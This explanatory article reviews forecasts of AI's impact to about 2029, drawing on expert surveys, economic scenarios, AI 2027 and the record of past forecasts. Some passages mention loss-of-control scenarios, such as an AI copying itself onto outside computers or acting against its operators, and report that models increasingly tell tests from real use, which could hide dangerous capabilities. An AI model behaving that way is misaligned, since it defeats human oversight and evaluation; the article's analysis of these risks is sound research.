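# Why the near-term impact of AI is hard to evaluate: from ordinary disruption to catastrophic harm within five years

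## What is being evaluated, and over what period?

General-purpose AI is software that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as holding a conversation, writing computer code, summarising a long document or making a picture from a description. Older, "narrow" AI does one task or a few similar ones. In early 2024 the most capable general-purpose models included OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra. People who knew these models well disagreed about what the next five years would bring. Some expected effects roughly like those of computers and the internet, such as changed jobs, new firms and new kinds of fraud. Others thought AI might help somebody kill a very large number of people in that time, or that people might lose control of the systems they had built.

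Some informed people keep both possibilities open. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini gave his predictions "very wide error bars". He would not be surprised if language models did most economically useful mental work better than human experts within three to five years, or if the models of five years from now were merely cheaper and better in "normal" ways.

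The period runs from 2024 to 2029, and about half of it has now passed. Five years is long enough in this field that a forecast is largely about systems nobody had built when the period began. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), which 75 experts wrote for an international summit process, projected recent trends to the end of 2026. By then, some models would train on 40 to 100 times as much computation as the largest models published in 2023, with methods that used it 3 to 20 times more efficiently. Together, these gains would amount to an effective increase of between 120 and 2,000 times.

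### Two readings of the question

The question "What will AI have done by 2029?" can be read narrowly, as covering only the models of 2024 and the tools people build around them, or broadly, as covering all the systems developers release up to 2029.

Expectations on the narrow reading were modest from the start. In May 2024 Bengio reported no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. The few studies of biological weapons did not clearly show that the models helped a malicious person more than the internet did. Experts broadly agreed that the models lacked the capabilities to escape human control. The philosopher Adam Bales observed in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025) that most people doubt that present AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and that worries about catastrophe are typically about the systems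 of the coming years or decades.

So a person can consistently expect little harm from GPT-4 and a great deal from AI by 2029. The only logical constraint is that a disaster must be at least as probable on the broad reading as on the narrow one, because the broad reading includes the narrow one. Someone who puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1% for the 2024 models and 5% for the whole line thinks that nearly all of the danger comes from later systems.

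Even under the narrow reading, the model being evaluated can change, because people can improve an old model without retraining it from scratch. Bengio cites techniques (further training on selected examples, access to tools, structured step-by-step reasoning) that raised scores on particular tests by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and in some cases by more than a twentyfold increase would have. A programmer in 2028 may therefore get a 2024 model to do things that its original testers never saw.

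Arguments about near-term risk often shift between the two readings. A trial in which a 2024 chatbot gave amateurs no useful help with a pathogen is good evidence about that chatbot but weak evidence about its successors four years later. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and treat an alarming result from a 2026 model as proof that people who were calm about GPT-4 misjudged it. The current dispute is mostly about the broad reading, which includes future models.

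### How large an outcome?

This literature has no standard threshold for "catastrophe". Ordinary disruption, at the low end of the scale, means changes in jobs, prices, firms and crime of a size that earlier technologies also caused. The most useful thresholds for greater harm come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (generalists with a strong record of prediction). The institute asked about a major harm event, which kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage, and a global catastrophe, which kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. At today's population, that is more than 800 million deaths.

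Other researchers define catastrophe differently. The experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a catastrophic level that started at, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, and that also included the collapse of democratic norms. Bales means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could result from a permanent dictatorship as well as from extinction.

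| Term | Threshold | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Major harm event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Catastrophic outcome | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | MIT |
| Global catastrophe | Death of more than 10% of people within five years | Forecasting Research Institute |
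| Existential catastrophe | Destruction of humanity's long-term potential | Bales |

A cyberattack that did $110 billion of damage and killed nobody would be a catastrophe in the MIT study and a major harm event in the institute's survey. Two percentages are therefore comparable only if they refer to the same row. The major harm threshold is also easier to reach through deaths than through damage. One airliner crash can meet the 50-death test, whereas only the costliest disasters reach $100 billion.

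Thresholds based on single large events miss harm that builds up through many small ones. The FBI counted nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. These losses came from many separate frauds and thefts, so even if they rose fivefold, no single event would meet the threshold. Bales focuses on this kind of harm, suggesting that disinformation, unemployment, surveillance and concentrated wealth might each be survivable alone but make one another much worse. He argues that this outcome is plausible enough to study, but doesn't claim that it is probable.

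Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Because the term describes how harm comes about rather than its size, loss of control can fall anywhere on the scale. If a system copied itself onto outside computers and then did nothing of note, the harm would be trivial, but the same failure in a far more capable system could end in a global catastrophe.

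Forecasts and surveys also differ in the role AI must play for a harm to count. AI may cause harm directly, as when a faulty system shuts down a power grid, or it may enable people to do something they could not otherwise have done. A forecasting question attributed to Carlini, which survives in a prediction-market copy as *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI systems*, counts only cases in which the AI system was the "primary cause", meaning legally or morally at fault. An attack by a terrorist who made a weapon with a chatbot's advice would probably not count, since the terrorist would be at fault. Respondents to the institute's survey, however, listed deliberate weaponisation by humans among the routes to a major AI-driven harm event.

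Enabling is the harder of the two to measure, because it requires comparing what people achieve with AI to what they would have achieved with only search engines, textbooks and colleagues. Researchers call the difference uplift. If an attacker would have succeeded without the AI, the uplift was zero, however much they used it.

### From capability to outcome

Several steps separate an AI system that can do something dangerous, such as find flaws in the software that hospitals run, from harm to people. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes them as a causal chain: somebody develops a capability, it becomes available to users, somebody uses it in a way that could do harm, a first harmful event follows, and that event leads to further damage. It helps to add defence as a separate step.

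It is already uncertain whether the system has this capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in real conditions. Scores can be too high, for instance when the training data included the test questions. They can also be too low, because performance depends heavily on the prompt and the examples chosen, so a failed test does not prove that the system lacks the skill.

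The developer next decides who gets access. It may keep the system in-house, sell supervised use of it, or publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, after which nobody can recall it. Diffusion, meaning regular use by many people and organisations, is slower and very uneven. Bengio and colleagues report that coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release, while medical systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Criminal groups need no such approval, so one may already have a copy of a system while hospital staff are still waiting for permission to use it.

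Then somebody has to use the system, and use it well, but both motives and skill are hard to forecast. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, experienced programmers believed AI was speeding them up on complex tasks when it was slowing them down by 19%. Attackers may similarly misjudge their tools.

Defenders can prevent major harm even when attackers are competent. The hospital's suppliers can run the same AI over their own code and repair the flaw before attackers exploit it, though it is still unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more from such systems. If an attack succeeds, the damage depends on backups, spare capacity and how quickly people notice. The WannaCry attack of 2017 cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, a figure that Bales uses to convey the scale of such incidents. To count as a major harm event by the financial test, an attack would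 have to cost several hundred times as much.

Uncertainty compounds along the chain. Suppose the chain has four links, and an analyst can only narrow the probability of each to a range whose top is three times its bottom. If all four estimates err in the same direction, the top of the final range is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times its bottom. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the top is typically closer to 9 times the bottom. That range is still wide enough for two careful people to disagree about whether a risk is negligible or urgent.

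How society will respond is also unknown. Bengio traced many of the disagreements among experts to different expectations about what steps people will take to limit the risks, how well those steps will work, and how fast AI will progress.

### Conditional forecasts

Forecasters deal with some of this by answering a narrower question. A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that some other stated thing happens. Suppose two people agree that the chance of a major harm event by 2029 is 2% if AI progress is slow and 20% if it is rapid. They differ only over how likely rapid progress is: one says 10%, the other 70%. The overall probability follows from

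P(harm) = P(harm if rapid) × P(rapid) + P(harm if slow) × P(slow).

The first person's estimate is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 3.8%, and the second's is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 14.6%. The estimates differ almost fourfold, even though the two people agree on how dangerous each kind of world would be. Better evidence about the pace of AI might bring their estimates closer together, but more research on biological weapons would not.

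The Forecasting Research Institute put several of its questions in this form. In its slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in its rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2031 in the slow scenario and $70 billion in the rapid one.

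Such answers are only as good as the stated condition. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the same panel, argues that even the slow scenario assumes contested advances, including progress in household robots that forecasters elsewhere do not expect until about 2032. If so, no scenario matches the views of someone who expects less than that, and the slow scenario is not a lower bound on progress.

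A forecast can also be conditional on what people do. According to MIT's Sloan business school, the experts in the MIT study judged the risks for 2025 to 2030 twice, once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are and once assuming that they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. A frightening figure under the first assumption is not a prediction that the harm will happen, because companies and governments may make those efforts.

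### The possible courses of AI progress to 2030

Bengio and colleagues describe four scenarios for the pace of AI development but don't assign them probabilities. The scenarios come from the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, which presents them as a baseline for analysing what happens later.

In the lowest scenario, progress stalls after 2025, much as the speed of passenger aircraft climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. The systems of 2030 quickly do tasks that take a person hours, but they still state falsehoods and need people to prompt and check them. If progress merely slows, as the discovery of antibiotics did after the 1960s, AI becomes a useful assistant that can use a computer for its owner but cannot reliably learn new skills. If progress continues at its recent pace, AI systems complete many computer-based professional tasks that might take a person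 a month, with people giving only high-level direction. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses humans across mental work, partly because AI systems increasingly contribute to their own development, though robots still lag behind.

Bengio and colleagues judge all four plausible and find little expert consensus on which is most likely. The answer depends on whether larger training runs keep producing gains, whether investors keep funding them, and whether AI can speed up AI research, all of which are disputed. Estimates differ widely even for computation, the easiest input to measure. One passage gives 125-fold growth by 2030 in the computation used to train the largest models, and another gives about 3,000-fold if the trend of the past few years continues. At fivefold growth per year, reaching the first figure would take three years and reaching the second would take about five.

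A consensus document tends to give a wide range of scenarios because its writers have to include every serious view, so the width of the range doesn't measure how unsure any single expert is. The weight each scenario deserves also changes over time. The stall scenario has progress stalling after 2025, so every substantial gain since then is evidence against it. The scenarios also describe only the pace of AI progress, which doesn't by itself determine harm. Existing systems could still cause a major harm event if progress slows, and good defences might prevent one even if progress is rapid.

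The range was much the same in May 2024, when Bengio wrote that experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid "even in the near future". He said the central question was whether more computation and refined techniques would be enough or new breakthroughs were needed. The 2026 scenarios describe those possibilities much more fully, but all of them remain open.

The starting point had changed by 2026. The 2024 review found no substantial evidence of sophisticated automated hacking, but Bengio and colleagues, drawing on work published before December 2025, report that an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software during a competition. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio told Transformer, in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that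 a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Both reviews concluded that the systems of their day lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. The second added that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so testing might miss a dangerous capability.

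## How far apart are the forecasts for the years to about 2030?

### Major harm events and catastrophes

The most direct forecasts of large-scale harm come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, industry staff, policy researchers and economists whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys monthly. In the wave from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert put the chance of a major harm event by 2050 at 62%. The median superforecaster put it at 70%, and the public at 35%.

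The institute also asked when such an event would happen, assuming it happened at all. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the experts' two medians (0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155) gives roughly a 15% chance of a major harm event by 2031.

That product is only a rough guide, because the person with the median answer to one question may be far from the median on the other. Suppose three experts put the chance of an event at 10%, 62% and 95%, and the chance that it would come early if it happened at 50%, 10% and 25% respectively. The medians are 62% and 25%, and their product is again about 15%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives 5%, 6% and 24%, with a median of 6%. With other answers, the product of the medians could be too low instead.

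Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation. Much of the 15% therefore covers the kinds of accidents and attacks that already happen without AI.

The medians for a global catastrophe caused by AI are far lower, and they depend heavily on the pace of progress.

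| Median expert's probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Ratio of rapid to slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The institute's headline was that rapid progress makes a catastrophe roughly five times as likely. The forecasts for 2050 and 2100 fit this, but the ratio for 2030 is about twelve. The difference deserves little weight, because few people have a feel for probabilities this small. If the median expert had said 0.2% instead of 0.08%, the ratio for 2030 would also have been five.

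Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether harm could ever grow to the point of killing a tenth of the world's population. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules long before then.

The MIT study of AI risks produced much higher numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, 2026) reports that 272 experts took part in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, answering again after seeing how the group had answered. According to MIT, the experts gave 18 of the 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, assuming companies and governments carry on as they are. The highest figure in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) is 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

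The probability for that one category is higher than the rough 15% for any major harm event, even though MIT's threshold for deaths is far higher. The definitions explain part of the gap, because MIT also counted intangible harm, but the method probably explains more. MIT FutureTech, the group that publishes the detailed results, says each expert divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert with no opinion who spread the points evenly would have put 20 of them on catastrophe. The published figures are also averages, which a few very worried experts can raise substantially. If nine experts say 1% and one says 90%, the average is about 10% and the median is 1%. The MIT figures are therefore more useful for ranking the risks than for comparing their probabilities with the institute's.

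### Dates for human-level AI

Much depends on how soon AI matches human experts. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, under a demanding definition. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

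The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters put the median date at 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so most of them apparently do not expect it within the five-year window.

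Some people in the industry expect it much sooner. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. By contrast, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares these views and argues that single dates make the disagreement look sharper than it is. One of his examples is Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for early forecasts. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to equal top human experts at virtually all mental work, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord forecasts a different milestone, AI that could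 take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years.

Ord recommends that most people adopt a similarly broad range, because well-informed people disagree and none of them can be confident that the others are wrong. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) partly supports him. It found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in their forecasts and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half, so a great deal of doubt would remain even if the experts came to agree.

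A forecast that spans a broad range of dates can put much or little of its probability on the next few years. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. Kokotajlo, who defines it somewhat differently, gives it about an even chance by 2030. A government that accepted Kokotajlo's number would have reason to act much more urgently than one that accepted Ord's.

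### Growth and jobs

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026: 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey. They first forecast how they expected the American economy to turn out, and then forecast it again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

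In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can handle almost all freelance programming jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, does years of research in months or days, and can control a robot helper in any home or factory. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios describe what AI can do, so respondents could still assume that regulation or habit would delay its use.

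On average, economists gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%. Karger and colleagues asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge closest to the truth, so 14% is not the probability that everything described in the rapid scenario will happen.

The table shows median forecasts of annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. It combines the industry and policy groups as "AI experts", as Karger and colleagues do in most of their results.

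| Group | 2025–2029, as expected | 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | 2045–2049, as expected | 2045–2049, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups' growth forecasts for the years to 2030 barely differ, and they are close to the average of about 2.4% over the previous five years. Even if AI progresses rapidly, the economists' median forecast is less than a percentage point higher. Over five years, annual growth of 3.3% instead of 2.5% would leave the economy about 4% larger.

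Members of the same group differ more. The middle half of the economists ranged from 2.0% to 3.0% in their ordinary forecasts and from 2.9% to 4.5% assuming rapid progress. Individual economists were also less certain about growth under rapid progress. In that scenario, the median economist gave a one-in-ten chance of growth below 1.2% and a one-in-ten chance of growth above 5.5%.

The long-run forecasts are further apart. Some AI experts predicted that economic growth would be well above 10% if AI progress is rapid. On the same assumption, the median expert on the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 and gave a one-in-ten chance that they would grow by at least 10%.

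The reason economists gave most often for expecting such capable systems to change the economy so little by 2030 was that new technologies spread slowly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers. They may also have relied too heavily on history. The survey displayed past data prominently beside each question, and Karger and colleagues accept that this may have drawn people's answers towards it.

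Amodei's forecast for jobs is far outside this range. In 2025 he suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The median economist in the survey expected 5% in 2030, and 6% if AI progress is rapid. Even for 2050, AI experts who assumed rapid progress expected only 8%.

The 6% figure already assumes AI that surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, so the gap means that Amodei either expects employers to replace workers much faster once they can or has in mind systems well beyond the rapid scenario. He also said only that unemployment "could" reach the level he gave, which leaves open how likely he thought it was.

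### Do people disagree about AI or about its effects?

Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about the economics but disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this with a variance decomposition. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean, and a decomposition divides it into parts that add up to the whole.

The researchers began with each respondent's own uncertainty. For some outcomes, respondents gave two sets of low, middle and high figures, one for the world as they expected it and one for the rapid scenario. For growth, the researchers fitted a bell curve to each set.

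The researchers then worked out what each respondent believed about the slow and moderate scenarios taken together. A respondent's overall forecast must be the average of their forecasts for rapid progress and for the other scenarios, weighted by probability. If an economist expects growth of 2.5% overall and 3.5% under rapid progress, which she thinks is 20% likely, her forecast for the other scenarios must be 2.25%, because 0.2 × 3.5 + 0.8 × 2.25 = 2.5. The researchers did the same for the variances and dropped respondents whose answers were inconsistent.

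Finally, they pooled the curves and split the total variance by scenario and by person. Labour force participation is the share of adults working or looking for work. For the economists, the four parts were as follows:

| Source of the spread | Growth, 2030 | Unemployment, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 81.0% | 56.7% |
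| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 15.3% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about which AI scenario will occur accounts for 0.3% of the variance in growth forecasts for 2030, while disagreement about what happens within a scenario accounts for 16.1%. Economists who picture the same level of AI still differ over how quickly firms will adopt it, whether new jobs will replace lost ones, and how governments will respond. These figures count against Cunningham's view, under which disagreement about the scenario would be large.

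Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is accounts for little of the difference between the economists' growth forecasts. A quarter of the economists put the chance at 6.7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more. If one economist says 6.7% and another says 20%, and both think rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 points. By contrast, the quartiles of the growth forecasts within the rapid scenario are 1.6 points apart.

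Karger and colleagues' conclusion is about long-run outcomes. The figures for 2030 show the same pattern, but in that year each economist's own uncertainty outweighs either kind of disagreement. Disagreement matters much more by 2050, when it accounts for about 40% of the variance in labour force participation.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the method has a weakness because each scenario bundles together many abilities, from writing software to washing dishes. Two people who assume "rapid progress" may be imagining different machines, and the decomposition would then count their disagreement about capability as one about economics. Karger and colleagues think the effect is small, because most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so in the same direction, expecting faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. The sample may also have missed the people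 with the most extreme expectations of AI, who would have made disagreement about capability look larger.

This result does not carry over to catastrophes. Suppose the same two economists accept the panel's median forecasts for a global catastrophe by 2030, 1% if progress is rapid and 0.08% otherwise. The one who gives rapid progress a 6.7% chance would put the overall risk at 0.14%, and the one who gives it a 20% chance would put it at 0.26%. Their disagreement about pace almost doubles the estimated risk, though it hardly changes the growth forecast. Evidence about the speed of AI progress is therefore more useful for estimating catastrophic risk than for forecasting growth over the next few years.

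### AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two widely read works of April 2025 describe opposite futures. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. Each generation of AI then helps to build the next, and progress accelerates until AI far exceeds people at everything. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect AI to transform the world radically within about a decade. They considered strong AI by 2027 plausible, but their median forecasts were later.

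In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect gradual improvements to have large effects in the long run. They think automating research will not remove the main obstacles, which are that AI needs data from real use and organisations need time to adopt it. They expect people to do many jobs better than the best AI for at least the next 50 years.

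In July 2025, members of both camps attended a two-day workshop, where they looked for strong disagreements about the near term but found none. Carlini then brought the authors together to write a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025.

Both sides expect AI to behave broadly like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, only faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the results would not be normal at all. They still disagree about whether and when it will come. This is closer to what Cunningham describes than to what Karger and colleagues found among economists.

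Even so, the two camps don't separate capability from adoption in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can build strong AGI entirely in a laboratory, because it has to learn from use in the world. If they are right, slow adoption also slows the growth of capability, and it makes less sense to ask whether people disagree about capability or about adoption.

Both sides thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that in early 2029 the world would "probably still look basically like it does today". People would still do most jobs, and AI would not be able to discover new science independently. The *AI 2027* side agreed with this "only barely". Its median dates for strong AGI at the time were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. All three were later than in April, when they were 2028, 2031 and 2031.

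### Has 2026 strained the agreement?

High test scores alone do not count against it, because both sides thought AI might outscore human experts by 2027 or 2028 on every major benchmark (a standard set of test problems) that the leading developers then reported. They also said they would not be very surprised if AI in late 2029 still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website.

There is more evidence against their picture of AI as mostly a tool that cannot work alone for long periods. One measure of independent work is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey in April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success on software tasks was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR,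 an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth that the median expert expected by December had therefore occurred before the survey closed.

Expectations of AI's long-term importance have risen too, though more slowly. Among experts who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the share who thought AI would most likely rank as a "technology of the century", like electricity, by 2040 grew from 38% to 53%.

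Governments have also begun to treat some models as more than ordinary products. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the United States suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June 2026. Shortly before, the panel had given even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The suspension is only weak evidence against the normal view, since governments have long controlled exports of other technologies with military uses.

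The forecast about work has held up better. In March 2026, Karger and colleagues judged that AI might already be affecting some groups of workers, but that its effect on the whole economy was still hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. The forecast about science is the easiest to refute, because a single well-documented discovery by an AI working on its own would be enough. The forecast about work could fail only if millions of jobs changed.

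According to Forethought, Kokotajlo's probability distribution in 2026 implied a 28% chance that AI would match top human experts during the current American presidential term, which ends in January 2029. He therefore still thought the joint forecast was more likely to be right than wrong. But someone who puts that chance at 28% and someone who puts it at 1% can both sign a statement about what will "probably" happen, even though they would prepare for the next two years very differently.

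## How well did earlier short-range forecasts do?

One way to decide whose forecast for 2029 to trust more is to check how accurate similar forecasts from a few years ago were. A common view of that record is that people underestimate how fast AI gains abilities and overestimate how fast those abilities change society. Testing this view requires grading forecasts of AI's abilities separately from forecasts of its social effects.

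### Forecasts of capability

In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 had known answers by September 2025, when the organisers reviewed the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

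Four of the known answers came from hard tests of AI. MATH has competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions up to postgraduate level, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result.

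| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events with a 20% chance happen often, so no single row, except perhaps the last, shows poor forecasting. But all four errors were in the same direction. If the four results had been unrelated, the chance of all four occurring would have been 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' numbers (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023) and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the results were closely related, because general improvements in language models tend to raise all the scores together. The table is therefore better evidence of one large mistake about the pace of progress than of four separate mistakes.

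The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had already seen forecasters underestimate AI progress. In 2021 the best AI system solved 6.9% of the problems in the MATH benchmark. Forecasters he had hired expected more than 50% by 2025, which struck him as fast, but within a year scores were far above what they had thought likely by then. Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023, which he graded in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result was slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU result was somewhat above his median. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), his forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while those of the superforecasters he had hired were again much too low. So at least some people could adjust their forecasts after the first surprise.

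In *What 2026 looks like*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a story about each year from 2022 to 2026, treating his predictions for one year as fact when he wrote the next. He published it more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. He correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into assistants that browse the web and use other software, and that developers would gain more by letting models work for longer than by making them bigger. He also foresaw the American restrictions on selling chips to China, but dated them to 2024 instead of 2022. He wrongly predicted that the chip shortage would ease in 2024.

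In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the essay with Kokotajlo and called its predictions "frighteningly accurate". In 2025, a reader scored the essay's predictions for 2022 to 2024, judging 19 of 35 completely right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share that was completely right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024.

Neither grading was rigorous. Kokotajlo judged his own work in the interview. The reader spent about an hour, relied mostly on intuition and changed several scores after consulting Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. People also singled out this essay partly because it had turned out well. A fair test would include the many other essays written in 2021 about the future of AI, including those now forgotten.

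*AI 2027* overestimated progress in its first year. Its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing, as Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), so it is reasonable to grade it as a forecast and not only as a warning. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that actual progress averaged about 65% of the speed in the scenario. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

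The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first to keep that one from dominating. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The choice of baseline also matters. METR's time horizon for coding at 80% success grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central projection from their April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

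Lifland and Kokotajlo had an obvious interest in grading themselves well, and they chose the measures, weights and baselines. But several of their choices lowered their grade. They preferred 65% to the more flattering 75%, and they scored themselves harshly on how much AI speeds up AI software research. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, explained that they had overestimated this speed-up for early 2025 because they wrote before METR's trial found that AI tools slowed programmers down. They then compared a revised estimate with their old forecast, which made progress look slower than it was.

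They also judged that most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were "on pace", but bias is harder to rule out in that verdict. For example, they had predicted that by late 2025, incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 would no longer happen unless users provoked them. After xAI's Grok chatbot began calling itself "MechaHitler", they judged it unclear whether this counted against the prediction.

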